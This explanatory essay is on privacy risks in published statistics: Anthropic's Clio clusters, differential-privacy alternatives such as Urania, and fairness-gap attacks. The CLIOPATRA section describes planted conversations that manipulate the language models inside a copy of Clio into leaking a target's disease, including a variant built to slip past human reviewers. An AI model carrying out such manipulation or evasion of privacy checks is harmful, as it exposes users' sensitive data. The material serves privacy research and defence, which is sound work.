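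Averages can reveal withheld values in the same way. The Index arranges users' requests in three levels, with small clusters inside larger ones. Suppose a large cluster has 100 conversations about tasks that would take a person 2.1 hours on average, or 210 hours in total. If the small clusters published within it contain 99 of those conversations and average 2 hours, they account for 198 hours, so the task in the remaining conversation would take 12 hours.

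Anthropic doesn't count the recovery of a number as a harm in itself. The reader of the first example learns that one conversation was very frustrating for somebody, but not for whom. Anthropic's list of harms has four entries:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning such a fact about the members of a small, identifiable group;
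- linking an identifiable organization to an activity it has not made public.

On this view, a recovered count is harmful if it leads to one of these. This could happen if the cluster is described so narrowly that a reader can name the people in it. Suppose a cluster covers 100 conversations about software that only Anna's laboratory uses, and one multiple-choice question is whether the user was looking for another job. If the recovered count is one, someone in the laboratory has asked Claude about leaving, and a manager may be able to guess who it was.

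A recovered count of zero can be worse. If the published figures show that none of the conversations was in the "no" category, the manager knows that everyone in the cluster was looking for another job. Statistical offices worry about this kind of disclosure, called group attribute disclosure, which can happen even when no figure is withheld.

Anthropic's definition of a successful attack allows for such cases, because an attacker doesn't have to narrow a cluster to one person. The number of candidates that counts as too few depends on the cluster's subject. Anthropic is much less concerned about narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty real people than about doing the same for a cluster about ending a relationship.

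Anthropic's position on recovered counts is harder to reconcile with the draft European guidelines on anonymization, which it also uses to assess its releases. By Anthropic's own summary, the guidelines require that no combination of attributes in the data be unique to one person. A single "high" in a cluster of 100 appears to be such a combination, even if nobody can name the person.

### The 2026 pilot and the Imperial audit

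In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the data came from business customers.

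The studies covered more personal topics than the Economic Index usually does. Oxford researchers, for example, wanted to know how people feel while they use Claude, and whether those feelings correlate with how Claude behaves.

The outside researchers could not query the data themselves. They wrote their questions, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them. Anthropic then ran the final questions on its own servers, and its staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. In each study, staff removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.4 per cent of the clusters, including descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This arrangement rules out the repeated queries that the attacks on Facebook and Diffix depended on.

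Anthropic also wanted an outside test before it released the results publicly. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters and a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers the system should withstand and what counts as a breach. The Imperial team had two weeks to identify users or breach the threat model in some other way. Anthropic gave them $1,000 of Claude credit and offered more if they needed it.

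According to Anthropic, the team identified no one and found no breach. The team did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project. When many people use the same tool, its distinctive wording can appear in all their conversations and carry over into Claude's description of the cluster. The team couldn't connect the project's use to any person, small group or organization, so Anthropic left the cluster in.

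It nevertheless plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions. It will also try the team's method on future releases. The link came from words rather than numbers, so rounding the counts would not have prevented it. A higher minimum would help, because only very widely used tools could then appear.

The result is good evidence that a skilled stranger can't easily identify people from these three studies. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know the user, because the threat model assumes an attacker limited to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media and public records. A colleague who saw what Anna asked Claude one afternoon knows more than that. The audit also covered only the clusters from the pilot, so it did not test the country and region figures in the Economic Index.

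Anthropic also considered attackers who add their own conversations during the sampling period, and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

### Can an attacker combine separate studies?

Anthropic argues that combining studies is "not an effective path to reidentification" because each study has its own random sample and time window. This is convincing for difference attacks, in which an attacker subtracts one count from another. If 1 per cent of all conversations concern some topic, a sample of 250,000 will contain about 2,500 of them, but chance typically moves that count up or down by about 50. The difference between two such counts varies by about 70, which hides the effect of any one conversation.

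Two samples will also have few conversations in common. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations it drew the samples from, but if there were 100 million, each study would take one in 400, and two studies would share only about 625.

Two samples can share people much more often than they share conversations. With those numbers, someone who had 200 conversations in the period would have about a 39 per cent chance of appearing in any one study and about a 16 per cent chance of appearing in both of two studies. An attacker would still need a way to recognize them, and nothing in the published results connects one study's clusters to another's, except when the subject is rare. If two studies each have a cluster about the same obscure tool, a reader can combine what both reveal about its users. Separate samples don't prevent this, because the attacker is learning about the group and doesn't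 need the same conversations.

Sampling also doesn't prevent readers from combining figures within one study. The figures all describe the same conversations, which is why subtraction worked in the frustration example.

Anthropic says it would revisit its argument if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows people over time. Some of its work has moved in that direction. Earlier editions of the Economic Index used separate weeks, such as 13 to 20 November 2025 and, as Anthropic (2026) reported in March, 5 to 12 February 2026. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day. That edition and the three pilot studies all cover April and May, so the releases now overlap in time and random sampling is the only remaining protection.

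The June edition also reports on a survey of about 9,700 users. Anthropic linked each person's answers to a random sample of up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. The published results are averages and trends, and Anthropic merged occupations with few respondents to protect their privacy. But the underlying records combine several weeks of someone's use with their occupation, country, gender and years of experience, details that many people could find out. If Anthropic published detailed tables from these records, they would resemble census tables much more closely than its clusters do.

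### How close these releases come to reconstruction

Reconstruction needs many statistics about each person. The January 2026 edition of the Index found just over 3,000 tasks in its million conversations. If the worldwide file gave 35 separate figures for each task, it would contain about 105,000 task figures, or roughly one for every ten conversations. DeSIA, the attack on small sets of counts, used one statistic for every four people in its main experiment, and the attack on the census used far more per person. The comparison is rough because the breakdowns by country and by type of request add to Anthropic's total.

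An average can also hide small groups about which there is much more information. If Anthropic published all 35 figures for a task with only 15 conversations, there would be more than two figures per conversation. The minimum removes most of these figures. If the minimum is also 15 for the breakdowns, Anthropic can publish how many of the 15 conversations were for work only if all of them were. For the smallest tasks, a breakdown row is therefore either missing or reveals that every conversation was in the same category.

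The figures are also hard to combine because the Index links each task to one other facet at a time, while the census tables linked sex, age, race and ethnicity in many different combinations. Suppose 60 of the 100 conversations about a task were for work, and Claude succeeded in 50 of the 100. The number of successful work conversations could be anything from 10 to 50. A reader therefore can't reconstruct the records of individual conversations, except where nearly all of them have the same value.

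The largest difference from the census tables is in what an attacker already knows. A neighbour who attacks the census tables knows that Anna was counted and which block she lived in. Someone looking for her in Anthropic's data normally can't know whether the sample includes any of her conversations or which cluster they are in, and Anna might not know either. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about a tenth of conversations cover several topics, although each goes into only one cluster. In Tamkin and colleagues' checks, about 3 per cent of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

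Geography is the main exception, because people usually know where someone lives. The raw Index file can include regions with fewer than 100 sampled conversations. If one company or university accounts for most of the use in a region, the common requests there could reveal what its staff are working on. These regions would be a sensible focus for the next audit.

An attacker who did recover a value would learn only Claude's judgment of a conversation, which could be wrong about the user. Anthropic warns that it has not checked the accuracy of Claude's judgments about users' emotions, and that Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. This makes the attack less informative but not necessarily less harmful, since a manager could act on a false inference about Anna as easily as on a true one.

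No one is publicly known to have used these statistics to expose a real user of Claude or ChatGPT. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker would have little reason to announce a success, and because the data are public, the companies and the user probably wouldn't notice one.

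## Planted conversations and minimum group sizes

A minimum group size protects a person only if the attacker doesn't control the rest of the group. Anyone can open a chatbot account and hold conversations, so outsiders can add records to the data behind a company's report. Researchers similarly padded Facebook's audiences with people they already knew about.

Suppose a company publishes a topic only if at least 50 conversations concern it, and an attacker wants to know whether Anna has asked about a certain rare disease. The attacker has 49 conversations with the AI about the disease. If Anna has asked about it once, the topic reaches 50 and appears in the report. Otherwise, the company withholds it. With a minimum of *C*, the attacker needs *C* − 1 matching records.

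Publishing ranges doesn't stop this boundary attack, which targets the minimum group size instead of a rounding step. The attacker only needs to see whether the topic appears, so the attack works whether the company gives the topic's size as "50–99" or gives no size at all. If the company raises the minimum to 500, the attacker has to plant 499 conversations, but the answer is just as certain.

The attacker must know how many other people asked about the disease. If one stranger did, the topic appears whether or not Anna asked. The researchers who attacked Facebook could find the right amount of padding by trial and error, but someone reading a report can try only once per edition. The attack therefore works best on subjects so rare that the target is the only likely member of the group.

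A minimum number of accounts has the same weakness. Anthropic required at least five accounts per work task in its first Economic Index, so an attacker could open four accounts and hold many conversations about the task from each. The task would then appear only if someone else had also used Claude for it.

Random sampling is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the company analyses one conversation in 400, which would be the rate in Anthropic's 2026 pilot if it drew each study from 100 million conversations. The attacker would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and would get exactly 49 only about 6 per cent of the time. An attacker who targets the account minimum doesn't need an exact count and can simply plant enough conversations from each of the four accounts. But Anna's conversation still has only a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample, however many conversations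 the attacker plants.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Counting reveals only whether somebody else belongs to the group. In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that planted conversations can reveal much more when the publisher also releases a written description of each group, as Anthropic does with Clio.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system. They gave it 1,000 real chats from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's research partners practised on, and added invented medical chats as targets. Each invented user had an age, a gender, several symptoms and a past or present disease from a list of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of diseases, and wanted to find out which disease the user had mentioned.

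The attacker planted 49 conversations, one fewer than the minimum of 50, so their cluster would appear only if it also contained someone else's chat, such as the target's. The planted conversations also manipulated the language models inside Clio so that the cluster's description would mention the target's medical history. The leak therefore came partly from the minimum and partly from the written description, which revealed what the target had said.

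Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on 100 target chats with each of four families of language models. In the version shown here, the attacker named a disease only when a published description gave one for someone who matched the target.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Correct, as a share of those | Correct guesses for the same chats without the attack |
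|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The last column comes from a language model that guessed using only the age, gender and symptom. With Qwen, the attacker extracted the medical history of nearly two-thirds of the targets and made only one mistake. With the Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attack worked on far fewer targets, but the attacker could still be sure of every answer.

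The attack can't recover a disease that Clio left out of its notes on the conversation. The disease appeared in 49 per cent of the notes made with Claude and 73 per cent of those made with Qwen. The Claude models tested were Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may include less in their notes or be harder to manipulate.

This attack is attribute inference aimed at one person, although Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe it as a reconstruction attack. To recover the records of everyone in the data, an attacker would have to plant a separate set of conversations for each person. Annamalai and colleagues did not test whether many such sets would interfere with one another.

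The attack worked on a smaller share of people in larger datasets, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Even among 100,000 chats, the attacker's answers were always correct, while guessing from the symptoms would have been right about half the time.

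In Clio's last automated check, a language model scores each description for privacy. Across the four model families, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and the check would have removed none of them. More than half scored 5 out of 5, often because they contained no names or places and the model rated age and gender as too common to identify anyone. The high scores that Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024 are therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and symptoms.

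### Would it work on a real release?

In its threat model for the 2026 pilot, Anthropic judges this kind of attack too difficult to be worthwhile because attackers don't know what the study will ask or when to plant their conversations. Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study has ended. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster to meet the minimums, and get past automated and human review.

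Keeping the window and the questions secret protects the pilot studies better than it protects the Economic Index. Anthropic now samples conversations for the Index every day, so an attacker can plant them at any time. The Index also sorts conversations into the same kinds of work tasks in each edition, so the attacker knows many of the questions in advance.

Annamalai and colleagues respond to sampling by arguing that an attacker can plant more conversations than necessary and make no guess when the target doesn't appear. Their figures suggest that this would achieve little. Among 100,000 chats, planting 1,000 conversations instead of 49 raised the share of targets in the same cluster as the planted conversations from 5 to 9 per cent. But Clio writes each description from a sample of only 50 conversations in the cluster, so with 1,000 planted, the sample would include the target's about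 one time in twenty. The attack would then reach fewer than one target in 200.

The target's conversation also has to be in the sample. At a sampling rate of 1 in 400 and a success rate of 2 per cent, an attack on a particular conversation would work about once in 20,000 attempts, and each attempt would require thousands of planted conversations. People who often discuss the same illness would be at greater risk, since the sample could include any of their conversations. Even so, Anthropic is probably right that nobody would use this method to learn about a particular person from its pilot studies.

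Human review is a weaker defence than sampling. Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack whose published descriptions look harmless to a human reader but still reveal the disease to the attacker. With the Claude models, it worked for 25 per cent of targets, against 26 per cent for the ordinary version. Anthropic's staff read every description from the pilot before release, but they might not notice one designed to look harmless.

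The danger is much greater for a company that analyses all its conversations and has only a few thousand. Annamalai and colleagues call any version of Clio that runs on 1,000 or 10,000 chats inherently unsafe. They also suggest that attackers could use fake accounts to get past the 100-user minimum in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, though they did not test this. That study publishes no cluster descriptions, so an attacker would have only the counts.

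In *Research highlight*, the privacy blogger Ted agrees that sampling and restricted access may make Clio safe enough in practice. But he objects that Anthropic's original analysis relied on neither. The analysis presented the design as private in itself and overlooked planted data, although researchers have known for decades that attackers can defeat minimum group sizes by adding records. Restricted access no longer applies to the pilot studies, because Anthropic has published the clusters it gave to the outside researchers.

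No one has published a test of the attack on Anthropic's real system. The Imperial College team received finished clusters, so it could not plant anything. Anthropic could settle most of the disagreement by letting auditors use test accounts for both the attacker and invented targets, without telling the staff who review the descriptions. Because so few targets would be sampled by chance, the auditors should put them into the sample deliberately, measure how often the rest of the attack succeeds, and multiply the result by the real sampling rate, which Anthropic would need to publish. Anthropic's reply would hold if fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeded, but not if reviewers missed most of the planted clusters and the sampling rate was one in ten.

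### Leaks without an attacker

Written descriptions can also expose people when nobody is attacking. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured this with canaries, which are distinctive strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, that a tester hides in data and then searches for in the output. He generated 3,000 conversations on 24 topics, put canaries in about 60 per cent of them, and grouped the conversations into 54 clusters. He then described each cluster by quoting example conversations from it.

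At least one canary leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2 per cent). Each description quoted so few conversations that only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8 per cent), so the risk to any one person was small.

Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. No canaries leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

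Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but his figures suggest that the minimum size prevented very few leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries. If they were the same clusters as before, at most two of them had been free of leaks, so the minimum alone would have left at least 30 of the 32 leaking. In that case, the deletions must have accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The test favoured the deletions, though, because Mehta knew what the canaries looked like. Real conversations also contain details that no pattern can catch, such as a description of someone's unusual job.

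His minimum also counts conversations instead of people, so a single user could supply all 25. Clio paraphrases conversations and also counts the accounts they come from, so it should leak far less often than 96 per cent of the time.

### Summaries with differential privacy

Differential privacy covers planted records without any special treatment. It limits how much the results can differ between a dataset with 49 planted conversations and Anna's, and one with the 49 alone. Researchers at Google used it to build an alternative to Clio, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe. Urania works in five steps:

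1. As in Clio, a language model summarizes each conversation and software converts the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. Urania adds random noise to the size of each cluster and drops the cluster if the result is below a minimum.
4. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
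5. A language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The third step weakens the counting attack. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 for the cluster sizes. A cluster exactly at the minimum then appears 73 per cent of the time, and a cluster one conversation short appears 27 per cent of the time. From this step, an attacker who started at even odds could become at most 73 per cent sure that Anna's conversation was in the cluster.

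The last two steps protect the descriptions. A disease that only Anna mentioned adds 1 to one keyword's count, which the noise can easily hide. The model that writes the description receives no conversations, so planted text can't reach it directly.

Quality drops considerably. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal guarantee. Topic coverage is the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

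| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic coverage | Comparisons in which an AI judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 90.7% | not reported |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

At its strictest setting, Urania missed more than nine-tenths of the topics, even though that setting's total ε of 5 is still a weak limit. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step. With more noise, it finds fewer usable centres and puts some so far from any real conversation that they end up with no conversations.

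The AI judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence that its summaries are better. When a language model scored each summary on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be less forgiving of such vague descriptions.

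Their test of privacy is also weak. They tried to tell from the summaries whether a dataset of about 100 conversations included a particular one about health. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for Urania. With 200 runs, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the difference between the two systems could easily be luck.

Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence from an attack on a version of Urania that they had made easier to attack by using the list of possible diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right only 15 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. Noise sometimes put the wrong disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on it. At ε = 50, the answers were right 58 to 100 per cent of the time. An ε of 25 formally allows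 one conversation to make a result about 72 billion times as likely. Urania therefore resisted this attack much better than its guarantee required, and the 2020 census system also did much better than its own guarantee required.

Newer systems are designed to lose less detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering with noisy counts of keywords, from which a language model proposes topics. Heavy noise leaves fewer keywords and broader topics, but the topics still make sense. In the paper's tests, this system did better overall than Urania, especially at small values of ε. Chen and colleagues instead ask analysts to list their questions in advance, then publish a table of invented records with similar statistics. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best existing method.

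### One conversation or one person

Google has since used Urania on real users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, published statistics on the roughly 800 that remained, and reported a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, one conversation can make a result at most about 4 per cent more likely.

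Random sampling makes such a small ε easier to achieve. If each conversation has a 1-in-400 chance of entering the sample, a procedure with an ε of 2.8 on the sample has an ε of about 0.04 on the full dataset.

The strict limit also meant that nobody could check the language model's judgments against the conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as general patterns rather than precise values.

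Their guarantee covers a single conversation, as Urania's does, so it is weaker for people who have many. For someone with 200 conversations about images, the limits add up to an ε of 8, which allows that person's data to make a result nearly 3,000 times as likely. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that one user's conversations can affect both the choice of clusters and the statistics for several of them. He proposes adding up each person's contributions and capping the total before adding noise, so that the guarantee covers each person however much they write. His system can measure only topics that the publisher has chosen in advance, so it would miss a use of a chatbot that the publisher hadn't anticipated. He tested the per-person guarantee on Amazon and Yelp reviews, but not on chatbot conversations.

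## Fairness statistics that reveal protected attributes

Someone who controls an AI model can learn about people without adding records to a dataset, by changing the model's predictions and asking how fair the new ones are. In the United States, lenders can't ask about race when they decide on credit, but they have to prove that their decisions don't discriminate. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes a common arrangement in which a model's developers never see protected attributes such as race and sex, but a separate compliance team does and tells the developers how fair each model is. This closely matches the setting of the reconstruction theorem, with each person's group as the secret bit.

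A common measure of fairness is the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{favourable predictions in group A}}{\text{people in group A}} - \frac{\text{favourable predictions outside A}}{\text{people outside A}}$$

### Learning one person's group

Suppose the test data covers 1,000 people, 100 of them in group A, and a model gives a favourable prediction only to Anna. The fairness gap is group A's rate of favourable predictions minus everyone else's. It is 1/100, or 0.01, if Anna belongs to A, and −1/900, or about −0.0011, if she doesn't, so this one statistic reveals whether she is in A.

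Rounding to two decimals doesn't hide it, because the possible answers are 0.01 and 0.00. Rounding to one decimal does, because both become 0.0. (Some software, including Python, prints the second as −0.0, which gives the answer away.)

The developer can get around one-decimal rounding with a boundary attack. Suppose they know the groups of six other people, five in A and one outside it. A model that favours only those six has a gap of 0.0489, just below 0.05, where the rounded value changes. The developer then adds Anna to the people the model favours.

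| Who gets a favourable prediction | Answer | If Anna is in A | If she isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anna | Exact | 0.0100 | −0.0011 |
| Only Anna | Two decimals | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Only Anna | One decimal | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Anna and the six | Exact | 0.0589 | 0.0478 |
| Anna and the six | One decimal | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A developer who knows nobody's group can search for the edge where the reported gap changes. They take one model with a reported gap of 0.0 and another with 0.1. If they replaced the first model's predictions with the second's, one person at a time, the reported gap would have to change from 0.0 to 0.1 at some point. The developer can find that point in about ten questions by repeatedly testing a halfway mixture. They can then learn any person's group by changing that person's prediction at the edge and asking for the gap once more.

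A compliance team might be suspicious of a model that approves only one applicant, so Hamman and colleagues show that two ordinary models are enough to reveal whether Anna is in A, if they differ only in their prediction for her. If the second model changes her prediction from unfavourable to favourable, the gap rises by 0.01 if she is in A and falls by 0.0011 if she isn't. Rounding to two decimals never hides the rise, because an increase of exactly 0.01 moves the rounded figure up by one step.

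Members of large groups are harder to expose. If A had 10,000 members, Anna would change the gap by only 0.0001, and rounding to two decimals would usually hide the change.

Reporting the gap without its sign does little to protect privacy. In the example, the developer can still tell 0.01 from 0.0011. If the groups are the same size, the developer can favour only Anna and Ben and check whether the gap is zero, which means they belong to different groups, or positive, which means they belong to the same one. The developer can repeat this with other people to sort everyone into two groups, and then needs to know only one person's group to label both.

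### Recovering everyone's group

Each person who gets a favourable prediction adds a fixed amount to the fairness gap or subtracts a fixed amount from it, depending on their group. Each reported gap therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown groups, and the gaps for 1,000 suitably varied models reveal the groups of all 1,000 people.

The developer needs fewer models if one group is small. Hamman and colleagues use compressed sensing, a method for solving equations that have too few measurements when most of the unknowns are zero. In effect, this means finding the solution that puts the fewest people in the smaller group. The number of models needed grows with k log(n/k), where k is the size of the smaller group and n is the total number of people.

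They tested the attack on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, using only the records of Black and White people, 10.4 per cent of whom were Black. They trained one model to predict income, then made variants by adding a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each person's predicted probability. The variants were about as accurate as the original, so none would have looked odd. The last column of the table averages the attack's accuracy for the two races, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

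| People | Questions | Races recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The attacker had exact gaps, and rounding them would hinder this attack more than the attack on one person. With 1,000 people, the random changes typically move the gap by only about 0.006, so most answers rounded to two decimals would take one of two or three values. Together, 400 such answers would carry at most about 600 bits of information, and identifying everyone's race takes at least about 480. Real attacks rarely come so close to the minimum, so the attacker would probably need many more questions or models that differ more.

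### Adding noise to the answers

Hamman and colleagues propose adding noise to each gap so that the answers satisfy differential privacy for every person's protected attribute. The simplest way is to add enough noise for the worst possible dataset. That noise has to be very large, because if a group has only two members, moving one to the other group can change the gap by about a half.

A method called Attribute-Conceal sets the amount of noise based on how much one person could change the gap in the actual dataset and in similar ones, with less weight given to datasets that differ more. If the amount of noise depended on the actual dataset alone, it could leak information. In the example with 1,000 people, a single answer at ε = 1 would be off by more than 0.067 half the time, compared with 0.35 for the simplest method. But if the developer asked ten questions under the same total ε, half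 of the answers would be off by more than 5.8, although a real gap can't exceed 1.

In the test with 400 questions about 1,000 people, Attribute-Conceal at ε = 100 cut the attacker's accuracy to 55 per cent. Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.0002 in the answers. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which implies that half of the answers would be off by more than about 0.26.

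Adding noise to counts works much better. The developer already knows the predictions, so the compliance team needs to supply only the number of members of A with a favourable prediction and the number without one. Changing Anna's group changes only one of these counts, by 1. If half of each group gets a favourable prediction, a gap calculated from the noisy counts at ε = 1 would typically be off by about 0.006, a tenth of the error with Attribute-Conceal. With ten questions under the same total ε, the typical error would be about 0.06. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of how restricted data affects audits, also notes that differential privacy suits tables of this kind because one record barely changes them. Someone who wants to test hundreds of models would still have to accept either weak protection or answers too noisy to be useful.

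Noise also makes unfairness harder to measure in small groups. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example in which the noise is ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. If the noise is added to counts, its effect on the rate is 100 times as large in the smaller group, because a miscount of one person changes that group's rate by one percentage point and the larger group's by 0.01 points.

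### Pass or fail

A compliance team might try to reveal less by saying only whether a model is fair enough. This still releases a range, since each answer shows which side of the pass mark the gap is on. If models pass when the gap is below 0.05, a developer can start with one model that passes and one that fails, and search between them for the edge as before. Learning all 1,000 people's groups would take about 1,010 questions, so limiting the answer to pass or fail adds only the roughly ten questions needed to find the edge.

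Hu and Lan (2020), in *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework*, tested an attack in which a developer generated 300 random models, rather than choosing them carefully, and a third party said which ones were fair enough. The developer then used integer programming to assign each record to a group in a way that fitted all 300 answers. On datasets of 500 communities and 1,000 credit users, the attack put about 21 per cent of them in the wrong group.

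That may be less impressive than it sounds, because Hu and Lan don't say how accurate it would have been to guess that everyone belonged to the larger group. If the groups had been equal in size, it would have taken at least 259 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers to reach 79 per cent accuracy for 1,000 people. Random models are unlikely to come so close to that limit, so unequal groups probably explain much of the success.

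Hu and Lan stopped the attack by having the third party either add noise before comparing a model with the pass mark, or pass models at random, with fairer ones slightly more likely to pass. In their main tests, the developer's software then found no set of groups that fitted all the answers. This is weak evidence of privacy, because an attacker can use a program that tolerates some wrong answers, as Cohen and Nissim did against Diffix. An honest developer also learns very little from the random method. If predictions are yes or no, its formula gives every model a 44 to 50 per cent chance of passing.

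Even an attacker who can't change the model can learn about people's protected attributes from the fact that it passes a fairness test. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who first guesses everyone's group from their other attributes, then changes the least certain guesses until the model would count as fair. On survey data from Texas, these changes raised the share of people whose race the attacker guessed correctly from 71.5 to 76.4 per cent. The attacker also had a large set of similar records that included race, so much of the accuracy came from those records.

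Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't prevent this improvement, because the improvement relies on a fact about whole groups. That also means the model would almost certainly have passed without Anna's data, so the improvement hardly counts as a breach of her privacy.

### Audits that hide the inputs

Some recent designs for fairness audits use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes such a system for hiring, in which applicants can choose to tell a trusted third party their race or sex and the employer supplies the model's predictions. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) explains how the third party splits each applicant's answer, coded as a number, into two parts. It adds a random number to make one part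 and subtracts the same number to make the other. Neither part alone is meant to reveal the answer, but the employer and the third party can use both to calculate a fairness statistic.

This protects the data during the calculation but doesn't stop the result from revealing it. If the employer submits a model that favours only Anna, the system will calculate a gap of 0.01 or −0.0011 without showing anyone her race, but the employer can then work out her race from the gap. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) makes the same objection to using this technique to train fair models, since it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Voluntary answers add to the risk because each person affects the gap more when fewer people respond.

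*P2NIA* (2025) avoids repeated questions by having a company give an auditor one artificial dataset, made with differential privacy, from which the auditor calculates every fairness statistic. The privacy guarantee holds however many statistics the auditor calculates, but the results can be less accurate. Zaccour and colleagues warn that artificial data can lose unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities. In their simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and health coverage, minimizing or anonymizing individual records could make fairness estimates unreliable. Noisy counts are the better choice if an auditor needs only a few parity gaps.

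### New York's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish fairness statistics instead of answering questions about them. An employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out what employers must publish in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the summary gives:

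- the number of applicants;
- the selection rate, or for tools that give scores, the share of applicants who scored above the median;
- the impact ratio, which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

It also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

The rule sets no minimum group size. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give its size and rate. In an invented example in the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and their rate is 75 per cent, so three scored above the median. These men make up 2.4 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor couldn't leave them out of the ratios. A rate rounded to one decimal place still reveals the exact count in any group of fewer than 1,000.

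The sensitive information in these summaries is how the tool judged someone, and an attacker uses that person's race and sex to find the right row. A colleague who knows that Anna applied and which group she belongs to can learn her result if the group's rate is 0 or 100 per cent. In a group of two with a rate of 50 per cent, an applicant who knows their own result can work out the other's.

Readers can't change the tool's predictions, so they can't use the developer's attacks. The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which makes it harder to know whether Anna is included. But it also allows an employer to use several years of its own data. If one audit covers three years and the next covers the same three plus a fourth, a reader can subtract the first from the second to get the fourth year's selections. A small category might have gained only one applicant that year.

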